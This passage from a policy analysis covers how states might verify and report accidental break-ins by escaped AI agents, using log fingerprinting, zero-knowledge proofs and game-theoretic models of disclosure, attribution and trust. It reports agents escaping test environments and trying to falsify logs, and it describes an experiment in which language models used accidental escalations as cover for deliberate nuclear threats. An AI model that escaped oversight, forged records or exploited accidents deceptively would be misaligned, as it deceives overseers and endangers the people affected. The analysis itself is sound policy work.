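A can make forgery harder by fixing the contents of the log before it has a reason to change them. Cryptographers do this with a commitment scheme, which *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes as an exchange in two phases. The sender first commits to a piece of data without giving the receiver any information about it, then later reveals the data in a way that guarantees the sender hasn't switched it. The first message can be a short digital fingerprint, which a computer calculates from the data and a secret random number. Changing a single character in the data would produce a different fingerprint.

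In the hospital case, the company could fingerprint its agents' logs every ten minutes and send the fingerprints to a public register that adds a time stamp. B would learn nothing about the agents from these fingerprints. After the break-in, A could show B the entries from 02:00 to 04:30, and B could check that they matched the fingerprints. An attacker would have ten minutes to rewrite the log, probably before it knew what B's investigators would find. If each entry had its own fingerprint, A could show B the entries it needed and keep the rest secret.

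A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has altered the log since the time stamp, but not that the log was accurate to begin with. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify logs, and a log falsified before it was fingerprinted would still match its fingerprint. The company therefore has to run its logging software where the agents can't reach it. B also needs some way to check for agents that the company never logged.

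Intent is harder to prove. An unaltered log could show that the agent's instructions did not mention a hospital, that it copied no patient records and that the company stopped it as soon as somebody noticed. But the log could not rule out that an official had arranged the escape. An attacker could give an agent a harmless task in a test environment, deliberately leave a gap in the environment's defences and wait for it to escape, and the log would still be accurate.

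Suppose an attacker can stage an accident half the time and can forge the log in 5 percent of the remaining cases. φ is then 0.525. Perfect cryptography would stop the forgeries but reduce φ only to 0.5. This reduction would not change B's decision at q = 0.6, where it would hold back anyway, or at q = 0.7, where it would retaliate unless φ were 0.43 or lower. Beyond a certain point, A therefore gains more from evidence about the people involved than from a better-protected log. B could ask for the messages between the company and the government, interview the engineers who built the test environment, or look at what A did afterwards, such as how quickly it sent the warning.

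### Answering a question without opening the log

A third party, such as a laboratory in a neutral country or an international agency, could read the whole log and tell B only whether it contained an order to attack. A would have to trust the third party not to leak the log, and B would have to trust that A had not bribed the third party or misled it about what it was reading.

The two states could instead agree on an inspection that collects only certain information. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the Open Skies Treaty does this. The treaty lets states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but the observed state may inspect the aircraft before takeoff to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors at the agreed resolutions. The observed state may also supply the aircraft itself. Similarly, A could examine B's inspection software before running it on the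 log, to make sure that the software would return only "yes" or "no". B would need to check that A had not tampered with the software afterwards.

Short answers can still reveal a lot if B can keep asking questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility in about a million. A and B should therefore agree on the list of questions before any incident.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for nuclear warheads. An inspector wants to confirm that a warhead is genuine, but its owner doesn't want to reveal the design. The owner secretly preloads a set of neutron detectors with the reverse of the pattern a genuine warhead would produce, so the counts start high where few neutrons will get through and low where many will. The inspector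 then sends neutrons through the warhead onto the detectors. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends at the same total, which reveals nothing about the design, whereas a fake would leave visible differences.

A dishonest owner might load the detectors to match a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on the warhead in question and which to use on one that both sides accept as genuine. If a cheating owner has a 50 percent chance of avoiding detection in each round, the chance of avoiding it through five rounds is about 3 percent.

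A could use a digital version to prove that a sealed log contained no instruction to contact an address outside the test network. This works for statements that a computer can check, but a computer can't check that "nobody in our government wanted this to happen." The inspector also has a genuine warhead to use for comparison, while no reference accident exists to compare the incident with.

A might also want to keep secret its rule for deciding what to black out, because the rule could show what A considers valuable. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) develops methods for committing to a hidden set of rules and then applying them, so that the other participants find out if the person in charge breaks them. B could use such a method to confirm that A blacked out lines by a rule it fixed in advance, rather than removing whatever was embarrassing.

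Companies can already fingerprint and time-stamp files cheaply, but proving what a state intended would require access to people and records that governments rarely allow. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues favoured AI verification as a subject for joint research, but it was still some way from being a tool that officials could use during an incident. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods and made later arms-control agreements easier.

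### Why silence about capabilities can look like bad news

Suppose A has proved that the break-in was an accident but has blacked out everything in the log about how the agent works. B no longer wants to retaliate, but it may still take precautions against A's agents, such as cutting network links or building more agents of its own. Suppose also that the hacking skill of A's agents is at level 1, 2 or 3, that B considers the three levels equally likely, and that the harm to A from B's precautions, in units, equals the level B expects.

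If A stays silent whatever its level, B expects level 2 and A loses 2. A level-1 state would rather prove its level and lose only 1. If it does, B concludes that a silent state is at level 2 or 3, and expects 2.5. A level-2 state then does better to prove its level too, losing 2 instead of 2.5. Only a level-3 state has nothing to gain by disclosing, so B takes silence as proof of level 3. Economists call this unravelling.

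In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that any facts the salesman withholds are very unfavourable, so he does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year.

Unravelling threatens A's plan to prove the accident and nothing more, because B may assume the worst about whatever A withholds. If A would benefit from looking strong in the dispute, B may infer that A is weak. Proving the accident could even make B more suspicious, because sharing part of the log shows that A has the records and a way to share them, and so chose to withhold the rest.

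### What stops the unravelling

Milgrom's result requires that disclosure is free and that the buyer can detect any withholding. B often couldn't detect it, because a level-3 state could show inspectors a level-1 agent and keep its best ones in another building. A level-1 state therefore can't prove its level just by showing an agent, and B has less reason to hold a state's silence against it. A state can prove that its agents have a certain skill much more easily than it can prove that they have no skills beyond it, so unravelling is a greater danger to a state that wants to look strong than to one that wants to look harmless.

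B may also doubt that A has any evidence to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, proposed that managers withhold information that would change their firm's share price but not its earnings, such as earnings forecasts, because investors don't know whether the managers have it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces only good results, so when there is no announcement, buyers can't tell whether the results were bad or inconclusive.

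The same doubt helps A in the three-level example. Suppose half the states at each level have no means of proving their level. States at levels 1 and 2 still disclose if they can, but the silent states now include some from those levels, so B expects a silent state to be at level 2.25 on average. A level-3 state therefore loses 2.25 by staying silent, instead of the 3 it would lose under full unravelling.

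Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that losses caused by disclosure itself can have a similar effect. If inspectors would also learn how A protects its networks, even a harmless state may prefer to stay silent. In the example, if this added loss exceeds 1, silence at every level is an equilibrium, because a level-1 state would lose more than 2 in total by disclosing and only 2 by staying silent. If the added loss exceeds 1.5, silence at every level is the only equilibrium. B can then treat A's silence as normal caution.

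*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies senders that don't want the receiver to learn everything, because a fully informed receiver would leave them with the least they would accept. A weak state would be in this position if its rival knew exactly how weak it was. The paper finds that the possible results of voluntary disclosure are virtually the same as if the sender could commit in advance to what it would reveal, so such a state won't necessarily end up disclosing everything. But having evidence is also a risk, because the paper finds that in some equilibria the sender does worse than if it had none to disclose.

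Experiments suggest that people are less suspicious of silence than the theory predicts. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had volunteers play a simple disclosure game in a laboratory. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and their beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders withheld information. Serious AI incidents between two states should be rare, so B would get little feedback. But B's intelligence analysts are paid to be suspicious, and A would be unwise to count on them making the same mistake.

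A safer solution is for A and B to agree before any incident that warnings will never include capability information. A then stays silent about its capabilities whatever its level, so B has no reason to change its estimate. In the three-level example, A always loses 2 under this rule. That is also its average loss without the rule, when it loses 1, 2 or 3 depending on its level.

In other situations a state can lose heavily without such a rule. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker doesn't know which, so it launches a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 either way. If an AI system can publicly prove whether the defender is strong, and acts in the defender's interest, it reveals when the defender is strong. The attacker then stays away, and the defender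 gets 3. But when the system is silent, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average falls from 2 to −3.5, even though the AI system does the best it can for the defender at every point.

The defender would keep its 2 if the AI system could commit to silence beforehand. Without that commitment, the system would speak whenever the defender turned out to be strong, because speaking would then gain the defender 1. In this example an AI adviser decides whether to disclose, but A's officials would face the same temptation after an incident. A level-1 state would gain 1 by breaking the rule, so it must expect to lose more than 1 if it does. The two states could use a form with no space for capability information and require the operators to return any message that includes it. They would also have to prevent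 A from giving the same information to a newspaper.

### Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitments

A may sometimes have to open much more of the log, for example because B is too suspicious to accept a yes-or-no answer. A then has to worry about how B will use what it sees. Suppose the full log would reveal secrets worth 6 to A, but opening it would save A 8 if B believed it and did not retaliate. A should open the log only if it is at least 75 percent sure that B will respond this way.

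*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) models a similar problem. Two countries are close to war over territory, and the first proposes a division. The second knows whether its own army is strong. The second also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors assessing its army would discover which. Suppose the first country would gain 3 by attacking the right place and lose 4 by attacking the wrong one. Without an inspection, it would lose 0.5 on average by attacking, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would gain 3 for certain.

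The second country therefore keeps inspectors out even if its army is strong. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little and they go to war. This is another exception to unravelling, and both countries would have been better off if the second could have proved its strength without revealing anything else.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose letting each side disclose on condition that the other has already bound itself to behave well. Each side submits a device, such as a computer program, that can read the other's. The second country's program reveals that country's secrets only if the first country's program is certain to accept the agreed division and leave the weak point alone. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the first country. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such devices, any efficient outcome can occur in equilibrium if it gives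 each side at least as much as it could secure while being punished.

If two programs each disclose only when they predict that the other will, the chain of predictions could go on forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having the programs cooperate unconditionally with a small probability at each step, so that the chain eventually ends. This makes the programs slightly exploitable.

In the hospital case, a program would ideally open A's log to B only if B was already bound to hold back if the log cleared A, and to use nothing else it learned. But reading a program's code might reveal the secrets it protects. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the secrets in a separate module, or putting copies of both sides' AI agents in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out forbidden information. They also note that a government would have to prove that the code it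 had shared controlled its behaviour. No human institution or AI system had these abilities when they wrote. A and B could manage a rougher version, in which A hands over the log only after B publicly promises to hold back if a neutral laboratory clears A.

### What the incident itself reveals

Even a perfect disclosure method can't hide that A has an agent able to break into a hospital network, because the incident itself shows it. How much B learns about A's capabilities depends on how much more likely such an incident is if A's agents are highly skilled than if they aren't.

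Suppose B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A has agents that can find previously unknown software flaws. The table compares three true messages about the break-in, from vague to detailed. The second and third columns give the chance that A would have an incident matching the message in a given year. The last column gives the harm B could prevent with the information, out of a possible 10.

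| What A tells B | If A has such agents | If A doesn't | B's new estimate that A has them | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system on our territory has disrupted one of your public services | 50% | 40% | 35% | 1 |
| An AI agent has entered your university hospital's network | 40% | 20% | 46% | 6 |
| The agent got in through an unknown flaw in the scanner software | 20% | 1% | 90% | 9 |

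The vaguest message reveals little about A's agents but is nearly useless, because B doesn't know which service to protect. Naming the hospital prevents 5 more units of harm and raises B's estimate by 11 percentage points. Adding the method prevents 3 more units and raises the estimate by 44 points. A would usually do best to name the place and omit the method.

Omitting the method protects less if B can discover it independently. The hospital's servers are in B's territory, and B's investigators may find the flaw within days. A would then have kept nothing secret and would have given B a reason to wonder what else A had left out. A should consider what B's records already contain before deciding what to omit.

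A could also claim the accident right away and withhold the method for a month. The claim can't wait, because B has reason to believe it only if it comes early. Suppose other hospitals in B use the same scanner, and there is a 5 percent chance each week that somebody else exploits the flaw and causes B a loss of 10. A four-week delay then causes B an average loss of 1.9. A could reduce that loss by reporting the flaw to the scanner's manufacturer, which would send all its customers an update. B's hospitals would get the repair without an explanation from A, though B might guess the connection if the update arrived just after the warning.

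Advice on defence can also help an attacker. Mattsson and colleagues prove that in a broad class of two-sided conflicts, public advice that always lets the defender find its best strategy also lets an equally capable attacker find its own. B's hospitals would use A's advice to protect themselves, but B's intelligence services might use the same advice to break into hospitals elsewhere.

Partial disclosure can avoid some of this. Another of their examples has four equally likely situations. With full information, the defender always wins in two of them and the attacker always wins in the other two, so each side wins half the time, as it would with no information. But if the adviser gives details only in the two situations where they help the defender, and sends one vague message in the other two, the defender wins three times in four. A could likewise pass on only the advice that helps defenders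 more than attackers.

However, B can learn from the pattern of A's omissions. Suppose that in eight incidents out of ten the agent got in through something trivial, such as an old password, and A says so. In the other two it used an unknown flaw, and A doesn't mention the method. B will soon recognise that silence means an unknown flaw. If A leaves the method out of every first message, B can infer only a 20 percent chance that the agent used an unknown flaw. B would then miss harmless and useful details in the other eight cases, although A could partly make up for this by attaching the same list of basic precautions to every warning.

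## How uncertain attribution undermines warnings

A can warn B only if A knows that the agent in the hospital is its own, and the warning helps only if B doesn't already blame somebody else. Attribution means finding out who caused an incident and whether they meant to. With an AI agent, B has to work out which system acted, who was running it, and whether anyone intended what it did. B can get one of these right and still be wrong about the others.

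### Which system, whose hands, what purpose

According to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), evidence of a cyberattack's origin may include the systems it targeted, the location of the servers it came from, and the language and style of the malicious code. Style is a clue to the person who wrote the code, but when an AI agent writes it, the style may identify only the model behind the agent.

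If state B traces an AI incident to a model that anyone can download, it has learned almost nothing about who was using it. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, note that open models are not far behind commercial ones and that the United States cannot control what other countries release. A stolen model could mislead B more seriously, because B may believe that only one company in state A has it. B would then identify the model correctly but blame A for what a thief had done, and A's honest denial would look like a lie. If A hadn't noticed the theft, it would also have had no reason to warn anyone.

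Governments had trouble identifying attackers long before AI agents existed. In 1998 the US Department of Defense discovered intruders taking sensitive data from military networks through Abu Dhabi. American forces were preparing for possible action against Iraq, so investigators blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In the later Titan Rain attacks, experts suspected the Chinese government. But according to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, Chinese civilians could have acted on their own, or another country could have altered its traces to make China look responsible.

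Some attackers pose as another state. American authorities concluded that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. Baliga and colleagues find that an attacker prefers to imitate a state that is already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the defender will readily believe evidence against it. A state whose AI agents often escape might attract imitators for the same reason. A record of prompt warnings would give that state some protection, since the attacked state would wonder why it had received no warning this time.

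Intent is the hardest of the three to establish. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant for more than a year while Iran blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage. The Democratic National Committee made the opposite mistake in 2018, when it told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack.

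When an AI agent breaks into state B's systems without being told to, it is less clear what it means to hold state A responsible. An engineer in A may have given the agent a harmless task, and the company may have been careless about which systems it could reach. Everyone in A can then truthfully say that they didn't intend the break-in, and B has to decide how much carelessness it will forgive.

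### Why one attacker's aggression emboldens the others

Baliga and colleagues study a defender with several possible attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to do so. The defender then sees a *signal*, meaning all its evidence about whether an attack happened and who was behind it, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. The signal can lead the defender to see an attack that didn't happen (a false alarm), miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker.

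An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it, so it attacks if x is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. The defender gains y from punishing the guilty party and loses 1 − y from punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates when its confidence that a suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − y. If y is 0.5, the defender has to be more than half sure, as B does in the hospital case.

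Suppose B has two rivals, A and C, and finds a trace that appears in 80 percent of A's attacks and 20 percent of C's. If both attack equally often, the trace comes from A 80 percent of the time, and B retaliates against A. If C starts attacking six times as often as A, the trace comes from A only 40 percent of the time, and B does not retaliate. A can now attack more often, even though neither A nor the skill of B's investigators has changed. More attacks by A also make B slightly less suspicious of C when the evidence points to C.

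This mutual encouragement is limited because B's suspicion depends on how often A and C attack relative to each other. If both double their attacks, each looks at least as suspicious as before and faces at least as much retaliation. Baliga and colleagues prove that the game has only one equilibrium, whereas many models of crime waves have several.

B therefore can't deter its rivals one at a time. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always suspected Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran could launch cyberattacks with impunity. The same problem affects a warning channel that connects only A and B. C's attacks make it harder for B to interpret incidents that might be A's, and C hasn't promised to explain any of them.

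### When better evidence leads to more attacks

More accurate evidence always helps B if it doesn't change how often others attack. But attackers who know how B investigates will adjust, and Baliga and colleagues show that some improvements in the evidence then weaken deterrence.

Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, because B can take each remaining alarm more seriously. Detecting more attacks helps if B can correctly identify who carried out the newly detected ones, or if it identifies attackers as well as before. But B can be better off missing an attack than detecting it without enough evidence to retaliate, because the unexplained attack makes evidence against other suspects less convincing. If fear of repeating the 1998 mistake made the United States unwilling to respond to a real Iraqi attack, it would have been better off never noticing the teenagers.

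Better detection can backfire. In one hypothetical example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and it retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who is responsible. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but its evidence about the attacks it detects is strong enough to act on. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it was missing, but they look like Saudi attacks. It can no longer trust evidence against Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating on that evidence and Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so evidence against Israel becomes less reliable too. In the new equilibrium, Iran never retaliates and both rivals attack whenever they can.

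Seeking more certainty can also backfire. In another example, the United States suspects North Korea when an attack appears to come from North Korean servers. This evidence appears in three-quarters of real attacks and in a quarter of cases where there was no attack. North Korea takes 25 percent of its opportunities to attack. American investigators then learn to recognize a piece of code that only North Korea uses and that they can find in a quarter of its attacks. Finding the code makes them certain, but they are now less sure than before when they don't find it, so the United States retaliates less often in those cases. As a result, North Korea takes 33 percent of its opportunities to attack.

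B's efforts to judge intent could have the same result. If B's investigators learned to find attack orders in some agents' logs, an incident whose logs contained no order would look more like an accident than it does today. An attacker who thought B would probably miss the order might then risk an attack that B's earlier suspicion had discouraged.

### What a "rogue AI" excuse would do to deterrence

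Retaliation deters an attacker only if the attacker cares about it. Generous and colleagues argue that sanctions, legal liability and even force might not work against a powerful AI system that can copy itself and secure its own computers and energy. In Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky's model, such a system would be an extra suspect that B can't deter. If aggressive suspects embolden the others, this one should too, though that is an inference from the model, not one of its results.

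Suppose that agents from A break into B's networks ten times a year, in six attacks and four accidents. B is 60 percent sure that any given break-in is an attack, so it retaliates. If accidents double to eight and attacks stay at six, B is only 43 percent sure and holds back. A then has less reason to restrain itself, and its attacks could rise to about eight, or half of all break-ins, before B was willing to retaliate again. This could happen even if nobody in A lied about an accident.

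If B accepts the claim "our AI went rogue" without evidence, every state with AI agents would have an excuse for attacking, and the excuse would sound more plausible the more often real agents escaped. B might reject the claim from everyone, but then a warning after a real accident would also be useless.

B could instead impose a smaller penalty after every break-in, such as sanctions that make A lose 3, whether or not A intended it. This would encourage A to secure its agents. But Baliga and colleagues find that giving a defender a milder way to retaliate can weaken deterrence, because a defender that isn't sure of the culprit will be tempted to use it instead of the harsher one. A state that values an attack at 5 won't attack if it expects to lose 8, but it will if it expects to lose only 3.

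B may do better to announce its policy in advance. In the model, a defender that can commit to a policy deters more attacks. After some kinds of evidence, it should retaliate more than it would without the commitment, but it may need to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. B could apply this to AI agents by promising leniency after an early warning with supporting records, and by treating a late, undocumented claim that an agent went rogue as it would treat an attack.

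### Whether A should own up

Now suppose that the break-in was an accident and A's government knows it. If A stays silent, B blames it with probability a, and A loses 8 through retaliation. If A admits that the agent was its own, it loses c for certain, through compensation, embarrassment and whatever the admission reveals about its AI systems. B also disbelieves A with probability u and retaliates. A does better by warning when

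c + 8u < 8a.

With a at 0.3 and c at 1, A expects to lose 2.4 by staying silent. If u is 0.1, A expects to lose 1.8 by admitting the accident, so it warns B. If u is 0.2, it expects to lose 2.6 by admitting the accident, so it stays silent. A's decision changes at u = 0.175. The table shows how changes in B's forensics (its methods for investigating an incident) would affect A.

| B's forensics | a | u | A's loss if silent | A's loss if it admits | A's choice |
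|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely trace an agent | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.4 | Silence |
| Sometimes trace an agent | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 | Warning |
| The same, but doubt more honest claims | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | Silence |
| Trace agents better | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 2.6 | Warning |
| Trace agents better, but brand more honest states as liars | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 | Silence |

A is more likely to warn B as B gets better at tracing agents to their owners, because A then has less chance of escaping blame. A is less likely to warn if B's investigators too often mistake accidents for attacks. In the last row, B is better at tracing agents than it was at the start, but A no longer warns it because A doesn't expect to be judged fairly. If a is below 0.125, A stays silent even when it is certain that B would believe it.

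These figures leave out some of A's reasons to warn B. If the warning also reduces a risk that both states share, A can subtract that gain from c. B may also punish a state it catches hiding an accident more severely than one that attacked openly, which would make silence worse for A.

A has to guess both a and u, probably within hours, and B may want it to guess wrong. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that can't reliably identify its attacker but can send signals about its ability to retaliate. In some equilibria the defender gains by sending noisy signals, which can sometimes deter the attacker. B could similarly exaggerate how well it traces agents. Such a bluff might persuade A to admit responsibility, but it would do harm if A also came to believe that B had already made up its mind.

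A's incentive to report an accident also depends on how honest other states are. When C caused six times as many incidents as A, a trace pointing to A was correct only 40 percent of the time. If C admitted two-thirds of its incidents, it would be responsible for only twice as many of the unclaimed ones as A, and the figure would rise to 67 percent. A would then be more likely to be blamed for an accident it hid, so it would have more reason to report it. One state's warnings might therefore encourage other states to warn, much as one state's attacks encourage others to attack.

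Sometimes A won't know whether the agent was its own. It could still tell B that a company had lost control of an agent, describe the traces that agent normally leaves, and let B compare them with the hospital's logs. A would admit less this way, and B would at least have another explanation to check before retaliating.

### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London included accidents of this kind in an experiment reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

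In each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. When a model chose an action at the level of nuclear threats or above, the software had a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident. It could tell its opponent in a public statement on a later turn, or say nothing.

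Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, and Payne reports that the models sometimes tried to exploit them. GPT-5.2 described one of its own accidents as a "madman" window, because the opponent might expect it to escalate unpredictably. In several games Claude reasoned that if the opponent didn't know an escalation was accidental, it could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, since both would look like parts of one plan. Gemini decided to use the reputation for recklessness it had gained from an accident to hold on to territory. In one game Claude also noted the risk that an accident had revealed its reluctance to escalate on purpose.

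The opponent saw only the action, so it could not distinguish an accident from a deliberate escalation. When a nuclear-level action went far beyond what a state had announced, the software kept it in the opponent's memory as a betrayal for longer than ordinary moves. The opponent could therefore remember an accident as a betrayal. After nuclear-level actions in general, opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

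The models also had little to gain from honesty. The game awarded territory to the side that escalated further, and players in several scenarios were told that backing down would look weak. A model had no logs to show its opponent and no neutral laboratory to confirm its story. In the hospital case, A wants to avoid retaliation, but in many of these games it helped to have a frightened opponent. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, so it would not be surprising if the models weren't candid about accidents either.

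This is weak evidence of how governments would behave. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistical conclusions about every finding, and that newer models may act differently. The results also depended heavily on the setting. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against the other models but 75 percent of its games with a deadline. Governments have advisers who disagree, diplomats who know their counterparts, and leaders who may be afraid. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and that language models may lack it. The experiment is better evidence of a temptation that a government might face, or that an AI adviser might recommend acting on.

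Admitting an accident may also fail to prevent retaliation if the intended action was itself hostile. GPT-5.2 reached full strategic nuclear war twice, both times by accident. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes that it called "strictly limited". It could have truthfully said that it never intended the outcome, but its opponent would still have had good reason to retaliate. A would be in the same position if it had sent the agent into B's hospital to spy and the agent had shut down the booking server by mistake.

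## How mistrust stops states from reporting and listening

B may trace the hospital agent correctly, receive a truthful warning from A and still retaliate, because it already mistrusted A before the incident. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as the probability a state assigns to its rival preferring to return cooperation rather than exploit it. Mistrust is a high prior that the rival means harm, and it may be correct. In the hospital case, q is only the probability that one particular break-in was an attack, but if B mistrusts A, it will start with a high q.

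### Why the most useful warnings are the hardest to prove

A needs a warning to avoid retaliation only when B's suspicion, q, is above 0.5. B accepts a log that an attacker could forge with probability φ only if φ is at most (1 − q)/q, which is one in nine at q = 0.9 and one in 19 at q = 0.95. The more suspicious B is, the better A's evidence has to be.

B also has less reason to examine the evidence. Perfect evidence would keep B from retaliating by mistake, reducing its expected loss by 6(1 − q), which is 2.4 at q = 0.6 and 0.6 at q = 0.9. If the delay and analysts' time needed for a proper examination amount to a loss of 1 for B, it will examine the log at q = 0.6 and refuse at q = 0.9. When B refuses, an innocent A loses 8 even though it could have proved its innocence. A could offer to pay for the examination, but B might not trust an examiner whom A had paid.

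A can do more by reducing q before anything serious happens. Suppose that B checks a series of small reports from A and finds them accurate, and that a friendly state is twice as likely as a hostile one to send each accurate report. If q starts at 0.9, two reports reduce it to about 0.69, and B can then accept evidence that an attacker could forge 44 percent of the time. After four reports q is 0.36, and B would hold back even without evidence. But a hostile state could send accurate reports about trivial matters, and if it did so as often as a friendly one, B would have no reason to lower q.

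### How small steps can build trust

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) shows that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Its main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who reassured Western governments in the late 1980s by withdrawing from positions in Europe that an expansionist leader would have kept.

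In Kydd's model, two states deal with each other twice, usually over something smaller the first time. Each state is benign or hostile. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) illustrates the model with the following payoffs for the second round.

| What happens | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits a cooperative rival | 1 | 2 |
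| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| Its rival exploits it | −1 | −1 |

First-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by a factor α. If α is too small, a hostile state cooperates in the first round to win trust, then exploits its rival when more is at stake. If α is too large, even a benign state won't risk cooperating. In between, only benign states cooperate in the first round, so each side learns whether the other is benign. With these payoffs, this happens when α lies between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t), where t is the probability that the rival is benign, for any t below 0.5.

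| Initial trust (t) | Smallest α that works | Largest α that works |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Kydd concluded that benign states can find a suitable first step "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The table supports his conclusion, but at 10 percent trust the first step has to be worth between 20 and 25 percent of the second. No government can measure the stakes of a diplomatic exchange that precisely.

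A and B might start by telling each other about minor software flaws that their agents had exploited. A hostile state would use a disclosed flaw at once if it was valuable enough, but would leave a nearly worthless one alone and wait for something better. Kydd (2000), in *Overcoming Mistrust*, finds that small first gestures can also build trust in groups of more than two, which would matter if other states joined the channel.

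Yoder and Haynes tested the two-round model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. A computer assigned each player to be benign or hostile and told both players the odds that the other was benign. As Kydd predicted, pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest, so cooperating at low stakes was weak evidence that a player was benign. But when players were told that the other had a one-in-three chance of being benign, benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at stakes where they would always cooperate under the model.

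Unlike governments, the players knew the exact payoffs and odds, but they couldn't talk to each other or consult anyone. The experiment also didn't test trust below one-third, where the range of suitable first steps is much narrower. Small steps probably help rivals that are moderately suspicious of each other, but there is little evidence that they would help if B were 90 percent sure that A was hostile.

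### When reporting pays

A channel that carries many small reports has to be worth using each time. Suppose that a report costs A 1 now, through embarrassment and whatever it reveals, and that a working channel is worth 0.2 to A in each later period, after subtracting the cost of later reports. If B catches A concealing an incident, it closes the channel for good. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight A puts on the next period compared with the present one. The future of the channel is worth 0.2δ + 0.2δ² + …, or 0.2δ/(1 − δ), so reporting pays if

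0.2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,

which requires δ to be at least 0.83.

Now suppose that in 10 percent of periods A fails to report something through an honest error, and B mistakes the failure for concealment and closes the channel. The channel survives each period with probability 0.9, so 0.9δ replaces δ in the condition and δ must be at least 0.93. The table gives the minimum δ for other costs and error rates.

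| Cost of a report | No mistaken closures | 5% of periods | 10% of periods | 20% of periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.93 | Never pays |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.96 | Never pays | Never pays |

Elections and coups also reduce δ. If there is a 10 percent chance in each period that a new leader in either country will abandon the channel, δ can't exceed 0.9, however patient A's officials are. A would then disclose incidents that cost 1 to report only if mistaken closures occurred in at most about 7 percent of periods.

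### Punishing a missed report without ending the channel

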